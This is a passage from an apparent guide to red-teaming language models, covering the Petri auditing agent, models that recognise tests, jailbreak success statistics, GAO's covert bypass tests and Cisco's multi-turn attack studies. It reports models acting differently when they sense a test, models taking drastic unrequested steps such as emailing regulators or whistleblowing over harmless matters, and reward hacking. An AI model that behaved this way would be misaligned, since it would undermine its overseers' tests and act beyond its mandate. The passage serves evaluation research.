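After 24 rounds, the three attackers retained 63%, 61% and 63% of their original variety, while their first-attempt success rates against the untrained defender had risen by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points. Variety fell late in the runs, after first rising in two of them, at one point to 1.66 times its starting level.

Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which weakens the formal statistics, but the runs agreed so closely that chance is an unlikely explanation. The attacks were single messages on 26 goals, and conversational attackers may narrow more or less than this.

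*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that successful attacks from its best trained models were slightly less varied than those from an untrained one. But among the trained models, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied, so greater success does not have to mean less variety. Adding a reward for variety helped in some runs, but it made training less stable, and other runs produced very poor attackers.

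Repetition among successful attacks matters most when the developer retests after a fix. If ninety of a hundred successful attacks exploit the same weakness, repairing it will cut the success rate sharply, even if the attacker hardly looked for other weaknesses.

### Petri, an auditing agent

The attackers described so far try to produce a specific failure chosen in advance. Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, lets testers explore broader questions, such as whether a model will encourage a user's delusions.

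A researcher describes a scenario in a paragraph of ordinary language, called a seed instruction. *Petri Concepts*, part of Meridian Labs' documentation for the Petri tool, gives the example of a person at the start of a manic episode who is unaware of it. A language model called the auditor receives the paragraph and invents the details. It writes a system prompt for the target, the model being tested, and then a first message from a user who has been awake for two days and wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada. The target receives only the system prompt and the message.

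The auditor reads the target's reply and writes the next message. If the scenario calls for tools, such as an email account, the auditor makes up their output and no real software runs. The conversation continues until the auditor ends it or reaches the turn limit, which is 30 by default.

The auditor can also return the conversation to an earlier point. The target then no longer has access to anything that came after that point, but the auditor does. If the target urges the user to talk to someone they trust, the auditor can go back and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip, without mentioning the savings. Petri therefore combines refinement with conversation, and a failure may appear only in the fifth version of an exchange. Readers need to know how many versions came before the failure to judge how easily the target failed.

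A third model, the judge, reads the finished transcript. It scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each dimension and gives written reasons that cite numbered messages. In the documentation's manic-episode example, the scores are 6 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 4 for concerning behaviour and 1 for awareness of being tested. The judge also assesses whether the auditor carried out the scenario, got stuck in a loop or created an implausible setting. Meridian Labs advises checking these ratings of the auditor before trusting the others.

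Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 scenarios. In some scenarios, a model working inside a fictional company found evidence of wrongdoing, and several models tried to report it to outsiders. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm. Without the transcripts, a whistleblowing score would not have revealed this.

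Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional". It said that 111 scenarios were too few to cover many unusual cases, that current models have limits as auditors, and that any set of scores leaves out part of what people want from a model. It recommended reading transcripts alongside the scores.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced the second version in January, adding 70 scenarios. For each target, two auditors each ran all 181 scenarios and three judges scored every transcript, giving 1,086 sets of scores. Anthropic considers these scores useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many scenarios invite each kind of misbehaviour.

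With the third version, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that people would see the results as neutral. This version separates the auditor from the target, which lets users modify either one. It also works with a companion tool called Bloom. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* says that Bloom generates scenarios from a description of a single behaviour.

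According to Meridian Labs' release notes, the judge sometimes refuses to score a transcript, and Petri now keeps such transcripts without a score. If judges refuse the most harmful transcripts most often, the average score of the rest will make the target look safer than it is.

| Tester | Cost | Coverage | Creativity | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | High; up to 30 minutes per attempt in the Scale AI study | Few goals, in depth | High, especially with knowledge of the subject | Low; skill and experience differ |
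| Crowds | About $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation in Anthropic's 2022 study, plus review | Many backgrounds, uneven effort | Varies widely between people | Low; a new crowd may find other faults |
| Automated attackers | Low per attempt | Thousands of attempts on listed goals | Can narrow with training | High if the tester fixes versions and settings, though replies still vary |
| Auditing agents | A few hours and a sizeable computing bill for a full Petri run | Many behaviours in simulated settings | Invents people and events from a short description | Moderate; the auditor improvises |

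A developer can use programs to search widely and experts to pursue the most promising results. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* warns that model providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, which is an extra obstacle for external testers.

### When the target notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's second version of Petri added a filter that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. The developers also revised the scenarios, adding realistic names and places and moving opportunities for misbehaviour to later in the conversation. Together, these changes reduced signs of test-awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But several models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, apparently because they overlooked the better-hidden opportunities,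 so a lower score for this behaviour didn't necessarily mean better judgement.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave a copy of each target two transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A copy that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit about half the time. The copies chose the audit in 10% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 1% for GPT-5.5 and 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

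The researchers then had the copy criticise several drafts of each auditor action and select the most realistic. This raised the rates to 26%, 7%, 6% and 23%, so the models could still identify most audits. The measure probably overstates the problem, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not check for one during a conversation.

The more realistic audits also revealed different failures. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests, but it often complied when the harm was part of routine work. GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour fell. Much of its score in the original audits came from drastic actions nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic scenarios rarely created the conditions for such actions.

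Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of computing on longer audits, with up to 235 auditor turns spread over many branches. The worst branches contained more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits but looked less like real use. Longer audits are therefore better for looking for any failure at all, and realistic ones for learning how the model will behave with customers.

Another remedy is to use real software or transcripts of real sessions. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that runs the target inside coding software, such as Claude Code, with the software's usual instructions and tools. In coding audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, a setup of this kind raised the realism rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts each audit from a transcript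 of a real coding session, so the auditor doesn't have to invent the background.

Making a test more realistic doesn't always change the result. In research from Anthropic's Fellows Program, giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the average realism rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The audits looked for reward hacking, in which a model meets the letter of a task but not its purpose, and its rate did not change significantly. The artificial settings do not seem to have distorted the results much, at least for this behaviour.

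### Harm to human testers

Some of the work is distressing. A red-teamer may have to think like a harasser or a terrorist, devise a plan such a person might follow, and then judge how harmful the model's reply is. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from content moderation because red-teamers help create the harmful material, whereas moderators review what other people have made. Some red-teamers have reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

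Nobody knows how common these effects are. Gillespie and colleagues found little research on red-teamers themselves, and much of the argument relies on comparisons with other work. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. The participants showed signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real, and they still showed some, to a lesser degree, when she communicated only by text. However, the crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 study generally felt positive about the task.

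Organisers can warn testers about the material, let them choose or refuse topics, and encourage breaks. Pendse and colleagues want employers to treat psychological harm like any other workplace hazard, and to borrow methods from actors and conflict photographers, who also have to leave disturbing work behind. Offering therapy may not be enough, because stigma, insecure jobs and confidentiality agreements can discourage testers from seeking help. Gillespie and colleagues therefore argue that an event was not necessarily safe just because nobody used the therapists on call. Volunteers and crowdworkers get only the support that organisers choose to provide.

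Automation spares people some of this exposure, but Gillespie and colleagues worry that it could also hide the human work that remains and draw resources away from those who do it. Petri selects the most concerning transcripts for human review. Its reviewers may read fewer conversations than a traditional red team, but a larger share of what they read is likely to be disturbing.

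## How results are scored and compared

A red-teaming test produces a set of transcripts and a verdict on each reply. Most red-teaming papers summarize these as an attack success rate (ASR), which readers use to compare the safety of systems or the strength of attacks. Two testers can get very different rates from the same transcripts, because "attack" can mean a single message, a whole conversation or every attempt at one goal.

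### Attempts, conversations and goals

Suppose the shop chooses ten goals for its test, such as getting the staff code, another customer's address or a refund without a receipt. An attacking model holds four conversations for each goal, and each conversation runs for five turns even if a failure occurs earlier. This gives 200 replies in 40 conversations. The judge marks 12 replies as failures, and these come from 8 conversations covering 5 of the goals.

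- ASR per attempt (one message and its reply) is 12 out of 200, or 6%.
- ASR per conversation is 8 out of 40, or 20%.
- ASR per goal is 5 out of 10, or 50%.

All three figures are correct. The rate per attempt is low partly because it includes opening questions that were unlikely to cause a failure. The rate per conversation estimates the chance that one customer succeeds within five turns. The rate per goal assumes an attacker who will start again three times. If the model had ended each conversation at the first failure, only the rate per attempt would have changed.

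In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft argue that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading, because a published ASR usually gives the share of goals met, not the share of attacks that worked. Researchers can therefore raise the figure by allowing more attempts at each goal and counting the goal as met if any attempt succeeds.

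### What repeated attempts do to the rate

Suppose a tester sends a request in *K* fresh conversations and each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, whatever happened in the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *K* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With a *p* of 3% and ten attempts, this is 26%.

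The formula applies to one goal at a time. Using it on an average over many goals can give a badly wrong answer. The three systems below all have a single-attempt ASR of 3%.

| How the weakness is spread | Goals met in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal succeeds 3% of the time | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| A tenth of the goals succeed 30% of the time, the rest never | 3% | 10% | 10% |
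| 3% of the goals always succeed, the rest never | 3% | 3% | 3% |

When *p* is an average across goals, the formula gives an upper limit, because an uneven spread always lowers the result. The developer of the last system can concentrate on a few goals, while the first system has a small weakness on every goal that a patient attacker will eventually find. A tester can tell these systems apart only by repeating each goal and publishing its results separately.

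The formula also doesn't apply to ten turns of one conversation, because each reply depends on the earlier ones, or to refinement, because *p* changes as the tester learns.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a real case of equal averages with different spreads. They sent 100 harmful prompts to Llama 2 models and collected 49 replies to each prompt under each of 49 combinations of settings. The single-reply ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many prompts less likely to work, but they gave a small chance to some prompts that previously had practically none, and a small chance is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

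Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for their own method and 31% for another, GCG. For their own method, they generated 392 replies to each prompt, used a scoring model to pick the most promising, and judged only that reply. For GCG, they generated and judged only one reply per prompt. Over 392 tries, a prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The figures therefore don't show which method is better, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 scored tries as well.

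Researchers took 160 prompts from another study and sent each one, unaltered, to a Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the prompts, at least one attempt succeeded. The best of the 17 attack methods in the original study had reached 88%, also with about 50 tries. The five-point gap means little because the two experiments used different judges, but most of the other methods had scored below 60% on this model. A new attack method's success can be credited to its design only if it beats plain repetition with the same number of tries.

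### When the judge makes mistakes

These calculations assume that every verdict is right. Suppose the shop runs 2,000 conversations, of which 100 (5%) contain a real failure. Its judge flags 90% of real failures (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of safe conversations (its specificity). It therefore flags 90 of the 100 failures and 95 of the 1,900 safe conversations. The shop reports 185 failures, or 9.25%, nearly double the true rate. More than half of the judge's flags are false alarms, even though it is right about 95% of all conversations.

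Repeated attempts make a false success more likely. If a tester holds twenty safe conversations about one goal and counts the goal as met if this judge flags any of them, the chance of a false success is 64%, assuming the judge's errors are independent.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. They write about correct and incorrect answers, but the algebra is the same for failures:

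true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 0.05, the true rate of 5%. This judge overstates any true rate below one third and understates any rate above it. A system that never failed would still appear to fail 5% of the time, so judge error can hide most of the difference between two very safe systems.

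The shop can only estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, by having people label some conversations and comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts. If it labels 100 real failures and 100 safe conversations and finds the rates above, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval from 0 to about 9%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from estimating specificity with only 100 safe conversations. Labelling more safe conversations would therefore narrow the interval, while running more automated conversations would barely change it. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot set first to find out which kind of label is worth paying for.

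The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates in the test as in the labelled set. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. On the first system, the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of safe replies, so the expected ASR is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the expected ASR is 46%. A reader would wrongly conclude that the second system is safer. In tests of real models, researchers found that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for a failure, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

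*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one set of labels to correct the scores of several models unless researchers can justify doing so. It also warns that when two models have nearly equal scores, even a small bias left after correction can put the wrong one ahead.

Attacks can also make a judge less reliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 replies that one widely used judge had flagged as harmful. The replies came from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. The human labelers agreed that 1,437 (22%) were harmful. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than chance.

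The four other judges would have scored better on a complete set of replies. The researchers left out the ones that the first judge had passed, which include the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. The 22% is more troubling, because an ASR is based on the number of flagged replies. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that people had confirmed. That attack generates a very large number of replies, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. The adjustment removes false alarms but doesn't add the failures that the judge missed, so it can leave a rate too low.

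Using several judges helps less than one might expect. For some harmful requests, the judges in this study agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. The researchers had more success when they collected several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

### Sounding compliant and giving real help

Even the human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* don't measure whether a reply was useful. Labellers counted a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its code wouldn't run or its instructions would fail. The share of flagged replies that would have helped a criminal may therefore be well below 22%. Earlier research cited in the study found that many supposed successes were invented or useless. Some models also give deliberately false answers that sound harmful, which mislead both the attacker and the judge.

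A willingness score shows whether the model still refuses harmful requests as it was trained to. This matters even when the model is incompetent, because it may become dangerous when its developer makes it more capable. Judging how dangerous a product is today requires a competence score, and usually an expert to check whether the model's instructions would work.

Some test prompts ask for things a model is allowed to provide, so answering them isn't a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 prompts that an earlier study had presented as violations of AI companies' policies, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts in the political activities category, they judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The earlier study had reported an ASR of over 80% for this category on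 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### How much a sample can show

Testers often have far more replies than independent pieces of evidence. Once the shop's assistant has confirmed part of the code, it is more likely to confirm the rest, so two failures in the same conversation tell the shop less than two failures in separate ones. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

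Here *m* is the number of scored replies in each conversation. The correlation *r* is 0 if replies in the same conversation are no more alike than replies in different ones, and 1 if they always get the same verdict. Suppose the shop scores ten replies in each of 100 conversations and finds that *r* is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 1,000 replies carry about as much information as 270 independent ones. If 10% of the replies are failures, the margin of error is about 3.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if all 1,000 were independent.

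Scoring each conversation once avoids this problem. But conversations can also resemble one another because they pursue the same goal or come from the same tester, as many did in Anthropic's 2022 study with crowdworkers. A tester who wants results that generalise to new goals needs to test more goals, because extra conversations about the same goals help much less.

Clustering matters just as much when a test finds no failures, because the calculations here assume independent trials. If a system's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no failures in 300 trials therefore makes rates much above 1% unlikely, but is compatible with a rate of 0.5% or 0.9%. As a rule of thumb, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is 3/*n*. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts against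 a system with a 1% failure rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The limit is higher if the trials are not independent. If the 300 trials were ten replies in each of 30 conversations, with the same correlation of 0.3, they would be worth about 81 independent trials and the limit would be nearly 4%. A judge that misses one successful attack in ten raises it further. The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Even if one automated attacker fails 300 times, a human expert with a different approach might succeed on the first try.

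### Turns or hours to the first failure

The attack success rate (ASR) measures how often the target fails within the turn limit, but not on which turn. Suppose two assistants each fail in six of twenty conversations of up to five turns, giving both an ASR of 30%. One fails on the first turn all six times, while the other fails once on turn two, twice on turn four and three times on turn five.

For the second assistant, the tester can calculate the risk at each turn by dividing the failures at that turn by the number of conversations still running. The risk is 1 in 20 at turn two, 2 in 19 at turn four and 3 in 17 at turn five. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the risk was still growing when the test stopped, and that ten turns would have produced a much higher failure rate. The first assistant did not fail at any later turn, so extra turns might have changed little. According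 to The Next Web, Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, and their success rates across 15 models ranged from 8% to 88%.

Conversations that end without a failure have to stay in the calculation. The average attack times in Scale AI's study of human attackers leave out every behaviour that the testers couldn't elicit, which makes the defences look quicker to break than they were. A tester can instead report the median over all conversations, or report that it is above the turn limit if fewer than half failed. For both assistants in the example, the median is more than five turns.

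Time is a better measure than attack success rate (ASR) when nearly every target eventually fails. A safeguard that raises the attacker's work from ten minutes to ten hours will stop many people, but a test that allows enough time records a success in both cases. However, the hours needed depend on the tester's skill and the system's response time, and the number of turns depends on how much the tester puts into each message. Both measures are therefore useful mainly for comparing systems attacked by the same people or programs.

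### Published rankings under equal conditions

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how much these choices affect published results. They rebuilt five multi-turn attack methods from other papers in a common framework and ran them on 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench against four target models. Each method had originally come with its own budget, retry rules and judge.

The researchers first tested each method with its original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then limited every method to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no fresh start after a failure. Separately, they replaced each method's own judge with three model judges and counted an attack as successful only if all three agreed. The results for GPT-4o show the effect of each change.

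| Attack method | Original budget, own judge | Common limit, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Common limit, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

When the methods are tested under the same conditions, the one ranked first falls to third and the one ranked fourth rises to first. The reasons vary by method. ActorBreaker loses more than half its successes when it can no longer restart with a new approach. FITD hardly depends on the budget, but it loses four fifths of its successes when the other judges must agree. On GPT-5, CoA's success rate drops from 81.1% under its own conditions to 11.3% under the shared ones.

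The new ranking isn't necessarily correct. Requiring three judges to agree removes false alarms, but it also discards real failures that one judge missed, and without human labels we can't tell how many. Banning fresh starts also disadvantages methods that rely on them, even though a real attacker could open a new chat. The shared conditions make the comparison fair for an attacker with that budget, but an attacker with more time might choose a different method.

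Small gaps in the table deserve little weight. On GPT-4o, Crescendo did slightly better with the tighter budget than with the looser one, probably by chance. Its final lead over XTeaming on that model was 12 of the 159 behaviours, which could also be chance, although Crescendo led on two of the other three models as well. XTeaming came first on the third, GPT-5.

The comparison between targets was more consistent than the comparison between attacks. GPT-5 had a lower attack success rate than GPT-4o for all five methods, under both their original conditions and the common ones. The size of its advantage was much less consistent, ranging from 11 to 50 percentage points under the original conditions alone. A buyer could reasonably conclude that GPT-5 resisted these attacks better, but not that it was safer by any particular amount.

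Zhang and colleagues recommend that anyone comparing methods publish the budget and the judge along with the attack success rate. Their results depend on one set of behaviours and on text-only conversations with no access to the target's system prompt, and they don't present the rates as absolute measures of safety.

### What one alarming transcript proves

Some red-teaming tests aim to show that a failure can happen, rather than to measure how often it does. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red-teaming an "existence proof", because a single example is enough.

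In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, released the results of covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that investigators prompted the four products that spring. Two produced information for a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties, and two for attacks on the electrical grid, including targets, locations and timing. Each took less than 12 hours. The safeguards responded every time, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators bypassed them with common techniques. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were feasible.

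These results are stronger than most reported successes because that last step went beyond a judge's opinion of how harmful a reply sounds. They show that, regardless of benchmark scores, the version of each product available to the public that spring would give usable help with a serious attack to someone willing to spend up to half a day on it.

These results are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the news coverage, notes that GAO tested each product once, assigned the scenarios at random and did not have a statistically significant sample. One success in one trial is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any success rate above 5%. If all four products had the same rate, four successes in four trials would put it above 47%, but there is little reason to assume this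 because the products and scenarios differed. Each trial was also a campaign of several hours, so neither figure measures the chance that a single message would succeed.

Even a complete record of only four trials is more informative than a single transcript picked from thousands. A genuine screenshot of a shocking reply on social media proves that the reply is possible, but without the number of failed attempts, readers cannot tell whether it took one try or a month of trying.

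GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but said the danger was how quickly the products assembled it, in hours instead of weeks or months. Measuring that advantage would require a comparison group of similar people planning with a search engine. GAO also cautioned that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

Press accounts differed over whether the safeguards had "failed", as GAO's Kevin Walsh put it, or had worked until someone circumvented them, which is closer to the wording of the written report. An attack success rate (ASR) would count all four tests as successes for the attacker either way. The hours the tests took could help distinguish the two if GAO had also timed the same requests with the safeguards switched off, but a covert tester using public accounts can't do that. Mascaro (2026) reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets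 platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that the companies largely responded that they were continuing to refine their products. To check whether a later version resists better, GAO would have to repeat the tests several times per product with the same scenarios and time limit. Outsiders can't easily do this because the published results call the products Platforms A to D and don't reveal which one produced which plan.

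## Whether single-prompt scores predict resistance in conversation

Suppose the shop is choosing a model for its assistant and has each developer's failure rate on single prompts. The argument against relying on those rates is that real attackers adapt to a model's replies, which makes them more successful, and more so against some models than others. The model with the lowest single-prompt failure rate may therefore not be the one that best resists a persistent customer. The argument depends on this difference between models. If conversation doubled every model's failure rate, the published rates would be too low, but the shop would still choose the right model.

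The claim about real attackers rests mostly on common sense. Cisco, a maker of network equipment that also sells AI security software, wrote in a blog post about its 2026 tests that conversation is "where attackers actually live", but gave no data on how attackers behave. People can be persistent. Anthropic's shopkeeping model gave discount codes to people who cajoled it over Slack, and GAO's investigators spent up to 12 hours on a chatbot. Neither case shows how many malicious users give up after one refusal, open a new chat or switch to another company's model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI expects them to try several models, but it gives no data either. Developers still have reason to test their models against persistent users, because a few determined people can do serious harm.

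### Cisco's tests of closed models

For Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI in *Proprietary Problems*. They sent 30,090 single prompts (2,006 per model) and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations (about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model). The attacker could change its approach after each reply in the multi-turn attacks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against nine of the models.

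| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
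| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

The other six, four Claude models and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, all failed between 12% and 17% of the multi-turn attacks.

The most useful comparison for the shop is between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. On single prompts they differ by about half a point, which could be chance, so a buyer with only those scores would have treated them as equals. Under multi-turn attack they differ by 13.5 points. That gap is too large to be chance, even if all the attacks in one conversation are counted as a single observation, which raises the margin of error to about 11 points.

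The two rows for Grok 4.1 Fast show the same model with its reasoning setting on and off. Turning reasoning on lowered the failure rate by 10 points on single prompts and by 45 points under multi-turn attack. Nothing else in the tests changed, so this is one of the cleanest comparisons in the study. A developer who tested the setting only with single prompts would have missed most of its benefit. Customers often can't tell which setting a product uses. Conley and Chang want developers to publish how such settings affect safety.

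Conley and Chang used five main attack strategies, such as role-play. The average success rate ranged only from 20% to 30% across strategies, but within each strategy the most and least resistant models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart, so success depended far more on the model than on the strategy. Conley and Chang recommend manually reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. That rule flags eight of the 15 models, including all three Nova models, but not Claude Opus 4.5, whose failure rate rose fivefold.

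Cisco has a commercial interest in these results. In its blog post, it concludes that protection has to move outside the model and promotes Cisco AI Defense, which provides such protection. Cisco also tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product would normally have. The rates therefore describe the models alone, and a finished assistant might be harder to break.

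### Whether the two tests were comparable

The last column of the table would measure the effect of conversation only if the two tests had the same goals, the same judge and equal budgets. Conley and Chang don't report matching any of these, and they describe their design as "comparative rather than causal".

The single-turn and multi-turn attacks appear to have had different goals. The most successful single prompts concerned hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. For the multi-turn attacks, the researchers list categories such as murder, where 61% succeeded, and bomb threats, where 4% did. Because success rates vary so much between categories, a change in the mix of goals could move a model's overall rate by tens of percentage points even if conversation had no effect. Cisco's team also chose prompts partly for their high success rates, so neither set represents what users typically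 send.

A single-prompt test also gives the attacker one try, while a multi-turn attack sends several messages. Conley and Chang give no turn limit, although The Next Web's account of the study mentions five turns. If a single prompt had the same chance of success on every goal, the formula for repeated attempts implies that GPT-5.4's rate would rise from 2.74% to its multi-turn rate of 24.68% after about ten tries in fresh chats. Claude Opus 4.5 would reach its multi-turn rate after about five tries, and Gemini 3 Pro after about seven. In practice it would take more tries, because some prompts almost never work. Even so, an attacker might achieve much of the increase by asking again, and the study didn't test this.

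Repetition can't explain why the Nova models failed less often in conversation than on single prompts. Conversation itself can't explain it either, if the attacker is skilled and the goals are the same. Such an attacker can open with the best single prompt and continue only if it fails, so being able to continue can't lower the success rate. The Nova results therefore suggest that the two tests used different goals or different kinds of attack. These models may be weak against some trick of wording in Cisco's prompt collection that the conversational attacker never tried.

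Comparisons within a column are more reliable, because every model faced the same prompts and the same attacking system. They show that the two tests can rank models differently, but not how much of the difference comes from conversation.

### The earlier study of open-weight models

Cisco had already reported a similar pattern in open-weight models. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) sent 1,024 single prompts to each of eight models and also ran conversations of 5 to 10 turns on average. All eight models failed more often in conversation, and the average failure rate rose from 13.1% to 64.2%.

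| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |

Chang and colleagues describe these as increases of two to ten times, but the rates in the table give 1.7 to 8.5 times.

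The design has the same gaps as the later study. The single prompts were a random sample from Cisco's private database, while the conversations used 96 preselected goals, with five strategies for each. One OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, both wrote the conversational attacks and judged whether they worked. Chang and colleagues consider this arrangement objective, but a judge that makes the same errors as the attacker may mistake a useless reply for a success. They acknowledge that the same prompt might succeed on a later try, and leave testing repeated prompts to future research.

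The order of the models changed less than the rates did. Mistral Large 2 was the most vulnerable in both tests, and three of the four safest models on single prompts remained among the four safest in conversation. The main exception was Gemma, which was fifth safest on single prompts and the safest in conversation. Chang and colleagues attribute this to Google's work on alignment. Gemma was also by far the smallest model in the group, and it may have struggled to follow a long exchange well enough to produce what the attacker wanted.

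### Comparisons that hold the goals constant

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a fair comparison in *MultiBreak*. Their benchmark contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals. They had another program write single prompts for the same goals. The conversations succeeded more often than the single prompts, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In one of the five categories where single prompts did worst, the success rate of six-turn conversations was 44.8 percentage points higher.

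Selection probably inflates that gap. Song and colleagues trained models to write the conversations, and added a new conversation only if it succeeded with at least 75% of the combinations of target model and judge. They describe no similar filter for the single prompts. The five categories are also ones where single prompts scored lowest, and some of those low scores may have been due to chance.

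Song and colleagues avoided part of this problem in a smaller experiment, in which their trained models turned 50 new harmful prompts from another dataset into conversations.

| Target | Original single prompt | 2 to 6 turns | 7 to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Conversation still raised the success rate, but by 3 to 13 percentage points, and the longer conversations were not reliably more successful than the shorter ones. With 50 prompts, a rate of 8% is only four successes, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

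*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tested the same attacks in both formats and found that they succeeded 21.0% of the time as single prompts and 24.1% as conversations. The differences were larger for individual models. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single prompt. On GPT-3.5, a third of the successful attacks worked only as a single prompt, and none worked only as a conversation. These models are long out of date, but the result suggests that changing the format can expose different failures even when the overall success rate hardly changes.

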